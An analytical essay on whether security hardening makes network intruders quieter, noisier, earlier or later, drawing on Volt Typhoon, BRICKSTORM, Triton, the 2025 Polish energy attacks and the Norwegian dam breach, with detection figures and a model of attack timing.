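Other features of these tests make defenders look better. Simulations mostly use known attacks, which security products are most likely to recognize. CISA's teams had only months to reach their goals, so they couldn't wait as long as a patient spy might. During SILENTSHIELD, the team didn't delete system logs, and after reaching its first goals, it used some less sophisticated methods to attract attention. In the 2024 report, the defenders started looking only because CISA had told them about the backdoor. Organizations that request or buy tests may also care more about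 security than those that don't.

The red-team exercises therefore probably understate the chance of detecting ordinary criminals, and are more likely to overstate the chance of detecting skilled intruders who want to stay hidden. Even so, the SILENTSHIELD team had been inside for about five months when CISA told the defenders about it. That was already longer than the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases, and there was no sign that the defenders were about to find the team.

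## Whether hardening makes intruders quieter

Hardening might keep out the clumsy intruders and leave only the quieter ones, or it might lead the same intruders to change their methods. Changes of method are easier to study because a few groups have broken into enough organizations for investigators to see how they choose tools and hiding places.

### Why legitimate tools are hard to judge

A password-stealing program has almost no legitimate use, so finding one on a server is suspicious no matter who put it there. But intruders who live off the land work through the same accounts as administrators and use the remote-desktop software and command-line tools that administrators routinely use. A defender who sees one of these tools running has to work out who is using it, from which machine, and whether that person normally uses it that way.

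Suppose administrators use such a tool 1,000 times a day and an intruder uses it once. If every use raised an alert, about 0.1% of the alerts would be real. If only 2% of the administrators' uses happen at night and the intruder also works at night, alerting only during those hours would make about one in 21 alerts real. But it would miss any intruder who works during the day.

Some intruders probably stay quiet deliberately. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, describes a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon that studies an organization's security measures and its staff's normal behavior before breaking in. In some cases, the group may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours to avoid triggering alerts.

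### Volt Typhoon

The agencies found signs that Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water, and the agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

Volt Typhoon typically gets in through a flaw in a firewall, router or similar device, obtains an administrator's password and logs in as that administrator. It then copies the database that holds the scrambled passwords of every account in the Windows network. After that it does very little except explore the network and return for newer passwords. At one victim it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. In terms of the compound formula, both the number of steps and the chance of detection at each step stay low.

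According to a fact sheet from IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, Volt Typhoon relies on a system's built-in functions rather than malware to maintain access. This is true of most of its activity, but CISA found a well-known password-stealing program on one victim's server and disguised programs for relaying traffic at another victim.

Volt Typhoon's quieter actions also left records. Copying the password database can produce distinctive entries in a Windows log that often lasts longer than the security log. The intruders' failed attempt to open an administrator's browsing history produced an error message. They deleted some logs, but Windows also records the clearing of its security log, and CISA advises investigating every such record because people rarely have a reason to clear it. At victims where the group stayed for years, nobody had recognized what the records meant. CISA says that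 many organizations have no baseline of normal activity to compare such records with.

### The utility in Littleton

One of the victims was the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. According to CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network*, the intruders gained access in February 2023, and the FBI alerted the utility that November, just before Thanksgiving. CyberInsider puts the stay at more than 300 days, and SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* puts it at 300. The FBI's warning came slightly less than 300 days after February 1, the earliest possible arrival date, so these figures probably include some time after the warning.

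The utility was already installing monitoring software from Dragos, an industrial security company. CyberInsider reports that the software had been in place since August, but the utility had not fully connected it to Dragos' threat-hunting service, in which analysts search for intruders. After the warning, the analysts found the intruders moving between machines close to the industrial equipment, according to Dragos (2025). The case study is marketing for the product, but it suggests that Volt Typhoon's lateral movement was visible once people had the right records and a reason to look at them.

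Accounts differ on how well the utility had divided its network. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarizes a Dark Reading article, credits segmentation with keeping the intruders out of the industrial network. But Dragos lists mixed office and industrial traffic on one network among the problems the utility had before it installed the software. If segmentation stopped the intruders, it didn't expose them, since the warning came from the FBI.

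### BRICKSTORM and machines without sensors

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continuing access to a machine. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant has investigated since March 2025 at US law firms, software providers and other companies, and attributes them to a suspected Chinese espionage group and others closely related to it. The intruders put the backdoor on appliances, such as network devices, that can't run EDR, and stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

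That figure is an average, which a few very long intrusions can raise a lot, so it isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage cases. Four intrusions of 200 days and one of 1,165 would also average 393 days, but their median would be 200. But the victims' logs often didn't go back to the first access, so some intrusions may have lasted longer than recorded.

The intruders usually moved from the appliances to the systems that run virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Many organizations run their most important servers as virtual machines and control them all from one management server. In at least two cases, the intruders used that server to copy virtual machines that held passwords. They read the files in the copies without switching the copies on, so the security software that was probably installed on the originals never ran on the copies.

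Mandiant sees this as part of a wider change. Intruders have long used firewalls, routers and similar devices as a way in, but Kutscher reports that they now carry out more of the attack from these devices, including exploring the network and moving through it. Some collect the data passing through the devices and don't need to touch a workstation or server.

### How common are quiet methods?

To measure how common living off the land is, researchers would need to know which tools intruders used after they got in. Mandiant's annual figures on how intruders first got in are a poor substitute, but they help show how methods have changed. The table, based on Kutscher, gives each entry method's share of the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the intruders got in.

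| Way in | What Mandiant counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Use of a publicly cataloged software flaw | – | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | Typically, the first sign of the intruder is a login with a valid account | 16% | 9% |
| E-mail phishing | Tricking someone by e-mail | 14% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | Tricking someone in a live conversation | – | 11% |

The share for stolen credentials fell by almost half, though we might expect it to rise if hardening were driving intruders toward valid accounts. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the table covers only the first step of an intrusion. A typical Volt Typhoon intrusion would count as an exploit, even though the group uses valid accounts for almost everything it does afterward. Many BRICKSTORM intrusions wouldn't appear in the table, because investigators couldn't tell how they began.

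Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) also reports a change in which malware intruders use. The hacking tool Cobalt Strike BEACON was the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, but it fell to fourth place in 2025. Intruders may have used it less because defenders had learned to recognize it. The two most common malware families in 2025 were a program for downloading other malicious software and the ransomware Akira, so the change in ranking shows that intruders replace their tools, but not that they have stopped using malware.

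### Did monitoring push intruders to these methods?

Quiet methods are also convenient. An intruder who uses the victim's tools doesn't have to write malware and keep it working. Kutscher gives several reasons, unrelated to EDR, for attacking network devices. Organizations are often slow to patch them, so intruders can keep using old flaws. The devices also have useful built-in administrative functions, and much of the traffic going in and out of the network passes through them. Convenience also gives ransomware gangs a reason to attack the systems that run virtual machines, since they can disable every virtual machine on a system at once.

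The clearest evidence here that pressure from defenders made an intruder quieter comes from one BRICKSTORM victim. After the organization began investigating, the intruders installed a new version of the backdoor. According to Yoder and colleagues, it was set to stay silent until a date months in the future. Convenience doesn't explain this, since the intruders gave up the use of that backdoor for months. The most obvious reason to do so is to outlast the investigation.

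Kutscher also describes intruders who created their own virtual machines inside a victim's network and worked from there. The victim's security team didn't know about these machines, so it hadn't installed monitoring software on them. Such a machine is also useful for storing tools, but setting one up takes extra work, and avoiding EDR is a plausible reason to do it.

These examples show that intruders work around monitoring, but spies would want to hide even from defenders with poor tools. To show that monitoring made intruders quieter, we would need evidence that they were noisier before monitoring improved or are noisier where it is weak.

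The timing suggests that EDR may have pushed intruders away from custom malware. The most capable groups that Hutchins and colleagues observed in 2011 still relied on custom malware. EDR can catch malware that nobody has seen before, which gives intruders a reason to prefer legitimate tools. Volt Typhoon's oldest known access dates from 2019 or earlier, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) described Chinese groups' growing interest in devices without EDR. But these accounts cover different groups, and none compares the timing of these changes with when victims installed EDR.

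Flaws also became easier to exploit in the same years. Kutscher reports that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and in 2025 it was an estimated seven days before. So network devices may have become more attractive because intruders had more unpatched flaws to use, whether or not EDR had made ordinary computers riskier for them.

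Volt Typhoon's similar behavior across targets counts against the idea that intruders adapt to each victim's defenses. If they did, the group should have been noisier at poorly defended organizations. CISA says the group tailors its methods to the victim but typically follows the same pattern everywhere, and that some victims were small organizations with limited security. Littleton could see little of what was happening on its industrial network, and according to MITRE, the intruders got in through a year-old firewall flaw. They could probably have been much noisier without Littleton noticing.

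However, Volt Typhoon might use quiet methods everywhere because it needs them at its best-defended targets. It might also do so because one careless intrusion could expose the others, as happened to the SolarWinds intruders after FireEye investigated a single phone registration. In either case, the group would be responding to monitoring in general rather than to each victim's defenses. An organization that hardened its own network would see little change in the group's behavior, which would make the effect of hardening very hard to measure.

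None of this evidence shows that faster patching or more network segments made intruders quieter after they got in, although either could have kept out the noisier ones.

### When hardening makes intruders more visible

Improved defenses can also push intruders toward methods that people are more likely to notice. E-mail phishing fell steadily in Mandiant's investigations, from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Kutscher links this to better automated defenses and says attackers have turned to voice phishing instead. Part of the change may be due to Mandiant refining how it classifies these methods, but this is still the clearest example of displacement in its figures.

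A phone call is harder for software to block than an e-mail, but the attacker has to talk to someone, who may become suspicious and report the call. In one campaign, callers pretended to be employees and asked help-desk staff to reset the employees' passwords. Staff may expose such a caller if they call the employee back on a known number before resetting the password. So whether displacement makes intruders quieter depends partly on how likely the remaining routes are to expose them.

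Avoiding EDR can similarly leave traces elsewhere. When the BRICKSTORM intruders copied a virtual machine, the management server recorded who ordered the copy and when, and its later deletion. In some cases they also turned on remote access to a server, or created an account and later removed it, and the server logged these actions. EDR may therefore have led the intruders to take extra steps, and those steps left telemetry, as the first two links of the claim about layered defense predict. The third link often fails because, as Kutscher finds, organizations frequently leave these logs out of their central monitoring.

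### When displacement cancels the gain

Suppose an intruder needs five steps to reach a target. On machines with EDR, defenders have an independent 20% chance of detecting each step, so they detect 67% of the intruders who take that route. On appliances, they have a 2% chance per step and detect only 10%. If one intruder in ten uses the appliances, defenders detect about 61% overall.

The organization then improves its EDR, which doubles the chance of detection on ordinary machines to 40% per step. The result depends on how many intruders switch to the appliances.

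| Share of intruders using appliances after the improvement | Share of all intruders detected |
|---|---|
| 10% (nobody switches) | 84% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 37% | 62% |
| 60% | 43% |

If more than about 37% of intruders use the appliances after the improvement, defenders detect fewer intruders than before, even though no detector has become worse. The organization may still be safer if the change makes some intruders give up. But it would do better to monitor the appliances as well. If it had left its EDR unchanged and raised the per-step chance of detection on appliances from 2% to 20%, it would detect 67% of intruders whichever route they took.

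### Are quiet intruders invisible?

Volt Typhoon and the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for a long time, but official guidance and the investigators' advice suggest several ways to detect intruders like them.

CISA recommends establishing a baseline of normal activity and looking for departures from it, such as two logins by the same person from distant places within a short time. It also recommends giving administrators separate accounts for ordinary work and only the access they need. If an organization allows administrative tools to run only from a few designated machines, any use from elsewhere becomes suspicious. Suppose this rule leaves one innocent use a day from other machines in the example of the tool that administrators use 1,000 times a day. An intruder working from an ordinary workstation would then cause half of the alerts, even during office hours. To avoid triggering one,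 the intruder would first have to take over a designated machine, another step that could fail or leave a trace.

Organizations should also send copies of their logs to a central system, where intruders can't alter them just by controlling the machine that produced them. Kutscher recommends an alert for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs, since an intruder may have turned off logging. But organizations have to keep the copies long enough to cover an intrusion, and storage is expensive. Detailed EDR records often last only seven to 30 days, and even logs kept for 360 days don't cover all of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

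Appliances may be easier to monitor than ordinary computers in one respect, because they produce much less innocent activity that could hide an intruder. Yoder and colleagues say that the addresses used to manage appliances should rarely contact the internet except to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer. Appliances should also rarely log in to Windows machines, and defenders can list the main exceptions in advance. An organization could therefore catch some of these intruders by checking its records of network traffic and logins to Windows machines, without installing anything on the appliances. It first needs a complete list of its appliances, which many organizations don't have.

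These intruders also have to get what they came for, which in the BRICKSTORM cases was often the e-mail of particular people, such as developers and system administrators. A log of mailbox access can record this even if nobody noticed the break-in, as happened at the US State Department in 2023. Yoder and colleagues recommend working out whose mail a spy would want and searching the access logs for those mailboxes as far back as the logs go.

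Several organizations have found the BRICKSTORM backdoor by scanning their backups, which sometimes still contained it after intruders had removed it from the live system. The scans look for features of the code because investigators never saw the same malware file at two victims. These successes show that defenders can find such intruders, but they don't establish a detection rate, because organizations that searched and missed the backdoor don't know they missed it. The scans also became possible only after Mandiant had studied the backdoor at earlier victims, so they would not have helped the first organizations the group broke into.

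## Industrial intrusions exposed by equipment shutdowns

Intruders in an office network mostly leave traces in computer records, which someone has to collect and read. At a factory or power station, they may also stop a turbine or open a valve, and the people who run the site can notice that without any security software. But they may not realize an intruder caused it. At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 and a Polish heating plant in 2025, people first blamed the effects of the attack on a mechanical failure or a contractor's mistake.

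### What an industrial site adds

A power station has office computers, but it also has controllers, which are small, specialized computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors. Operators supervise the controllers from a central control system, and engineers reprogram them from an engineering workstation. The industry calls this equipment operational technology, or OT.

The safety instrumented system, separate from the ordinary controllers, stops the process when readings become dangerous. It may also stop the process when it finds a fault in itself, because a stopped plant is safer than one running without protection. In either case, operators learn that something is wrong but not whether an intruder caused it.

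Some sites also have mechanical protection, such as a valve that opens automatically when pressure gets too high. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points out that such devices limit the damage an intruder can do even after taking over the safety controllers.

An intruder may be able to stop production by compromising only the control system, but to cause an explosion they would usually have to disable the safety instrumented system as well.

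### The two Triton shutdowns

Triton, also called Trisis, is malware made to reprogram Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. FireEye described it in December 2017, after an attack on a plant it didn't name. According to Tripwire, the intruders had got into the plant's control system and could have shut the plant down from there. They attacked the safety controllers instead, which FireEye took as a sign that they wanted to do as much damage as possible.

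The intruders gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and deployed Triton from it, according to FireEye, quoted by CircleID (2017). Schneider added, in Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*, that someone had left the system in "program" mode, the setting for changing what the controllers do.

The Triconex system shut down on a Saturday evening in June 2017, when most engineers were away. The company called in Schneider, which blamed a mechanical failure. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who responded to the later shutdown, described this at a 2019 conference. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, he says the June investigation was "insufficient" and gave the intruders another two months in the network. They ran their programs several times in June and July. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator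 says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) quotes him calling it "a missed opportunity" to identify them.

On August 4, the malware tried to reprogram a controller, which detected an anomaly and shut the plant down. This time the owner investigated and found the intruders. Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast* reports that FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruders had been developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. Schneider also reported a misstep by the malware.

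The US Department of Justice (2022) unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute. Threatpost reports that the indictment describes a campaign from May to September 2017 that led to two emergency shutdowns. By those dates, the June shutdown came within two months of the campaign's start. The indictment's claims are allegations, but they match what Gutmanis and FireEye had already described.

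Schneider and Gutmanis emphasize different failures. In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, experts from Schneider and the consultancy ARC say that human errors enabled the attack and that the controller shut the plant down as designed. Both Schneider and Gutmanis had commercial interests, since Schneider made the controller and Gutmanis was about to join Dragos, which sells industrial monitoring. But they could both be right, because the safety system stopped the plant in June and again in August, and people misunderstood the first shutdown.

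#### Was the June diagnosis unreasonable?

The June diagnosis was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose ordinary faults shut down a plant's safety system once every two years on average, and attacks do so at one plant in 10,000 each year. Then about one shutdown in 5,000 results from an attack, so engineers who blame a fault will nearly always be right.

A second shutdown within two months should make them more suspicious. Ordinary faults would cause one about 8% of the time, and an intruder still working on the system might cause one 50% of the time. But this raises the odds of an attack only about sixfold, to roughly one in 800.

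Engineers therefore need a rule that certain events get checked for an attack even when an attack seems unlikely. If each check cost $10,000, the industry in this example would spend about $50 million to find one attack. That could be reasonable for petrochemical plants, where an attack might kill people, but not for bakeries. Few companies seem to have decided which events justify a check. According to Dragos' *Launched*, which summarizes the company's review of 2025, 82% of organizations lack clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should trigger a cyber investigation.

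### Did the layers work, or did the intruders slip?

Triton shows how a barrier can force intruders to take an extra step. The attackers could already stop the plant, and they would not have needed to touch the safety controllers if the control system alone could have caused a disaster. Because the safety system was independent, they had to reprogram specialized equipment, and they made at least one mistake doing so.

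However, people at the plant noticed only the intruders' failures. The intruders reached the engineering workstation, loaded their programs onto it and ran them repeatedly without being discovered. In the failed-attempt model, the chance of detecting a success was close to zero. The chance of detecting a failure was high, though people recognized only one of two shutdowns as an attack.

Suppose intruders have to reprogram six controllers, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of causing a shutdown. The chance of at least one shutdown is then 88%. If the intruders practice on their own equipment first and cut the risk to 2% per attempt, that chance falls to 11%, even though the plant has the same defensive layers.

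More careful intruders would still have left some traces at the Saudi plant, because they would have had to log in to the workstation remotely, put their files on it and send new programs to the controllers. A security team could have looked for all of these, but Dark Reading notes that engineering teams, not security teams, usually look after safety systems. The simplest warning might have been an alert when a controller was in "program" mode, and so open to changes, while no engineer was changing it. That alert would not have required anyone to identify an intruder.

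If nobody had noticed these traces, the next sign might have been an accident that the safety system failed to prevent. Intruders who gain access and then wait, as Volt Typhoon did at US utilities, may give operators no physical sign until they attack.

The group behind Triton has also had time to learn from its mistake. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) reported that FireEye had found the same attacker at another critical infrastructure facility. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the Russian institute was still targeting the energy sector five years after the Saudi shutdowns.

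### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during a period of snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes all the attacks as purely destructive. In July 2026, the Polish authorities attributed them to Russia's Federal Security Service.

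At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the controllers that let grid operators supervise the sites remotely. The operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity generation continued. The intruders had enough access to disrupt generation too, though CERT Polska says losing all 30 sites would not have made the Polish grid unstable.

After the attack, investigators recovered traces of the intruders' earlier activity. On December 8, the intruders changed the settings of computers used to display and control the equipment at one or more farms. On December 25, they scanned networks and tried to log in at every farm that used a particular brand of controller.

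#### A comparison of two kinds of password

The control computers at these farms allow a rare comparison between weaker and stronger barriers. Some still had the default password from when they were installed. The intruders logged in to these without any sign of guessing and later destroyed the data on them. Other computers had a different password, and investigators found failed attempts to break it. The intruders didn't damage any of these computers.

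The intruders, the campaign and the type of computer were the same, so the password probably explains most of the difference. It protected the computers and made the intruders noisier, which fits the first two links of the claim. CERT Polska doesn't say how many computers had each kind of password, and the failed logins don't seem to have warned anyone in time to protect the rest of the equipment. But this is more direct evidence that hardening creates noise than most breach investigations provide.

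#### What EDR stopped at the large heating plant

At the large heating plant, the intruders tried to destroy data across the office network with a wiper, a program that overwrites and deletes files. The antivirus software didn't detect it, but the EDR software did, using decoy files that trigger an alert when a program starts to change them, as a wiper must. The EDR software stopped the wiper on more than 100 computers where it was already running. The intruders tried a slightly modified version later that day, and it also failed, but they used another method to overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server.

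The EDR detected the wiper at the last possible moment. CERT Polska found suspicious activity at the plant dating back to March–May 2025, at least seven months before the attack. By July, someone had explored the industrial systems and copied the database of every account in the Windows network. The EDR had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords shortly before that, but it didn't prevent the copying. CERT Polska thinks the pattern suggests that the same group was behind the activity in early and late 2025, but it couldn't confirm this.

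The intruders mostly moved between computers over remote-desktop connections, as the plant's own staff did, and in the earlier period they worked mainly during business hours. They became much easier to detect when they started destroying files, which no administrator would do on 100 computers at once. An intruder who only wanted information would have had no reason to destroy files.

#### The turbine that a contractor seemed to have stopped

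The same morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the outage only for information. The operators restored the equipment before any customers lost heat.

CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), based on an investigation of more than three months, confirms the attack. The intruders had come from a wind farm over the private cellular network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator, then through a controller at the plant that still had its default password.

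The plant had records of the intruders for up to 11 days before the turbine stopped. They tried to log in to its firewall and failed, then tried again three days later. Unable to log in, they scanned the internal network on a Sunday, tried to find passwords for two computers the next day, and connected to three controllers on Christmas Day. Blocking their logins therefore did produce signs of the intrusion. But the plant still blamed a contractor when the turbine stopped, so these records had evidently not led anyone to suspect an intrusion.

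The intruders were active that day from about 5:30 a.m. to 10:10, and were still in the network when staff started repairs at about 7:30. To get the equipment running again, the operators restored the controllers to their factory settings, which also deleted the logs. The intruders reset equipment at the wind farm and damaged the controller they had used to get in. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router had older software that kept its logs through a reset.

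This is especially difficult for industrial sites because people want heat or electricity back quickly, and the quickest repair may erase the evidence that someone caused the failure. If this had been the only attack that day, CERT Polska would have had much less reason to investigate, and the outage might have been recorded as a contractor's error.

### The Norwegian dam

On April 7, 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and left it open for four hours before anyone noticed. The released water was the first known sign of the intrusion. According to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025), the valve's web-based control panel had a weak password. The owner noticed the abnormal activity that day and reported it to the authorities on April 10. Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in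 April* (2025) reports that in August, the head of Norway's counter-intelligence agency blamed Russian hackers.

Nobody was hurt. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) puts the extra flow at 497 liters per second, or about 7 million liters over four hours, in a riverbed that could handle 20,000 liters per second.

Because there were so few barriers, the hackers needed few steps to open the valve, and defenders had few chances to notice them before then. The physical effect exposed them, but only after the water had flowed for hours. People would probably have noticed a dangerous flood sooner, but would also have had less time to prevent harm.

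### How quickly industrial sites detect intruders

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, each year surveys people who work on industrial security. The table combines figures from SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking*, Christopher's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), and Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). The number of organizations with incidents is estimated from the percentages.

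| Survey | Respondents | Had an incident in the past year | Detection within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 530 | – | About 60% of respondents said they could do this |
| 2025 | 330 | 22% (about 73) | 49% of incidents |
| 2026 | 696 | 34% (about 237) | 41% of incidents |

According to Help Net Security, 2026 brought the first slowdown since SANS began tracking detection, and the figure was above half in both earlier years. Christopher's report gives 49%, but 13% of respondents with incidents didn't know how long detection took. Leaving them out raises the figure to 56%, which may explain why the two sources differ.

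The fall from 49% to 41% could also be due to chance, since it is well within normal sampling variation for a survey with only about 73 incidents in 2025. The respondents or the questions may have changed as well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), the share reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31% in a year, which is hard to explain by a change in attackers alone.

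Detection within a day is much faster than Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time, but the surveys rely on self-reports, and many of the incidents were easy to notice. In the 2025 survey, 38% of incidents involved ransomware, and in the 2026 survey, 72% caused downtime. Still, 17% of the incidents in the 2025 survey took more than a month to detect.

Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* reports that 30% of the company's incident-response cases in 2025 began because someone noticed that "something seemed wrong" in operations. Dragos also estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. These figures come from its own investigations and assessments. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, in many cases nobody had ever collected the records needed to tell whether an attack was involved. An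 unknown number of attacks may therefore have been recorded as equipment failures and would be missing from detection statistics.

Monitoring seems to help a lot. Dragos reports that organizations with comprehensive visibility of their industrial networks detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with an industry average of 42 days. Dragos sells this monitoring, and companies that buy it probably also have more staff and better plans, so monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The SANS survey gives some independent support, since dedicated industrial detection platforms caught 38% of the 2026 incidents, more than any other method.

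The claim that barriers themselves make intruders more visible has less support. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that intruders moved quickly through poorly divided networks, while in well-designed ones "the same intrusions were slower, louder, and easier to manage." It attributes the difference to network structure, not to tools or staffing. This closely matches what advocates of layered security predict, but the article doesn't count the intrusions or measure how loud they were, and SANS sells courses on designing such networks. The failed logins in Poland are much more limited evidence, but they are traces that specific barriers produced.

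## Whether hardening makes attackers act early or wait

Volt Typhoon kept its access to some US infrastructure for years without using it to disrupt anything. Better security might make such an intruder strike sooner or wait longer, depending on the kind of security. An earlier attack could do less harm and would give a warning. An intruder who expects to lose unused access has a reason to strike early, but one who expects to lose access by using it has a reason to wait for a better occasion.

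### A model of when to attack

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker who has one secret way to attack a target, such as a software flaw nobody else knows about. Each year, the attacker sees how much an attack would be worth then (the "stakes") and decides whether to attack. The stakes might be low in peacetime and high in a war. The attacker doesn't know what the stakes will be in future years, only how likely each level is.

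Two probabilities describe the means of attack:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.

The attacker's best policy is to choose a threshold and attack whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, g the average gain when they do, and w the value today of one unit of gain next year. The means of attack is then worth:

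V = pg / (1 − w[pS + (1 − p)P])

The top of the fraction is the expected gain in one year. The term in square brackets is the probability that the means of attack survives the year, used or unused. Raising the threshold increases the gain per attack, but the attacker attacks less often and may lose the opportunity altogether.

Suppose a roll of a six-sided die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, P is 0.9 and S is 0.5. An attacker who strikes every year gains an average of 3.5 per strike, so V is 3.5/0.55, or 6.36. An attacker who waits for at least a 3 strikes in two-thirds of years and gains an average of 4.5 per strike, so V is 3/0.43, or 6.98. That threshold gives the highest V, while waiting for a 6 gives only 4.

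| Defenses | P | S | Best threshold | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.98 |
| Faster patching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.36 |
| Better detection after use | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.55 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.92 |

Faster patching makes the attacker attack immediately, while better detection after a means of attack is used makes the attacker wait. People call both of these hardening, so hardening can either bring attacks forward or delay them. But all the changes in the table make the means of attack less valuable.

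This is a reason to doubt that hardening will force an early, visible attempt. The more reliably defenders catch an attack and fix the vulnerability it used, the less an attacker wants to try when little is at stake. Defenders who want both an early attempt and a good chance of noticing it must also make unused access expire quickly. In the last row of the table, defenders combine reliable detection with quick expiry, and the attacker strikes somewhat earlier than in the starting case.

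### Which defenses push which way

The patching example is slightly oversimplified. It sets P and S both to 0.5, so using the attack doesn't make the attacker any more likely to lose it, and there is no reason to wait. In practice, faster patching should also lower S, because it closes flaws that defenders discover through an attack. If S falls in the same proportion as P, to 0.28, the best threshold is still 1, but waiting for a 2 is almost as good (4.65 against 4.67).

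Monitoring can also encourage attackers either to wait or to act early. Axelrod and Iliev note that both S and P depend on how vigilant the target is. If defenders notice only the attack itself, monitoring lowers S and encourages waiting. If they also search for intruders who are lying low, as some organizations did when they scanned their backups for BRICKSTORM, they lower P and give those intruders a reason to act early.

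Extra barriers may not affect timing. If a better-divided network halves the gain from every attack, V halves at every threshold and the best threshold stays the same. That threshold changes only if the barriers reduce some gains more than others.

This matters most when rare occasions are worth far more than ordinary ones, as Axelrod and Iliev think is typical of international conflict. Suppose the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with P at 0.9 and S at 0.5 as before. The best threshold is now 16, which the stakes reach in one year in three. One attacker in six will lose the means of attack before using it, but waiting is still the better policy. If the defenders could limit the gain from any attack to 8, for example by keeping manual controls that work without computers, the best threshold would fall to 4, and attackers would have no reason to wait for the highest stakes.

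Some attackers have no reason to wait. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same every year, so they do best by attacking as soon and for as long as possible. In this model, hardening can stop such criminals or reduce their income, but it can't give them a reason to wait.

The example also leaves out punishment. If each attack leads to sanctions or arrests equal to a loss of 2 units, attacking at stakes of 1 is a net loss, and even an attacker whose access will soon expire should not attack. Axelrod and Iliev say that attackers should count such indirect losses, along with the increased vigilance after an attack becomes public.

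### How well the model fits its own cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. They think the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used it as soon as they could because it was stealthy but relied on four secret flaws that others might find. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, and the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Under the model, an attack with so little stealth should be worth saving, but Axelrod and Iliev argue that the stakes were high because Iran felt it had to respond quickly to attacks on itself.

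Chinese industrial espionage is harder to explain, because it went on for years at moderate stakes and victims often discovered it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the Chinese expected their methods to stop working soon, or some targets not to notice. The fourth case, which isn't a cyberattack, is China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Other countries then invested in their own supplies, so China couldn't use the same threat again. According to the model, China should have saved the threat for something more important.

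These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured S, P or the stakes independently, so an attack that comes earlier than expected can always be explained by a low P or high stakes. The one case that clearly doesn't fit is classed as the attacker's mistake. None of the four cases compares a well-hardened target with a poorly hardened one, and we would need that comparison to tell whether defenders can change an attacker's timing.

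The available figures for P and S are old. For P, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers over three years, which would put P close to 1. For S, attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker lasted 312 days on average. Axelrod and Iliev expected that a growing market for such flaws would lower P, because more people would be looking for them, and that attackers would therefore use them sooner.

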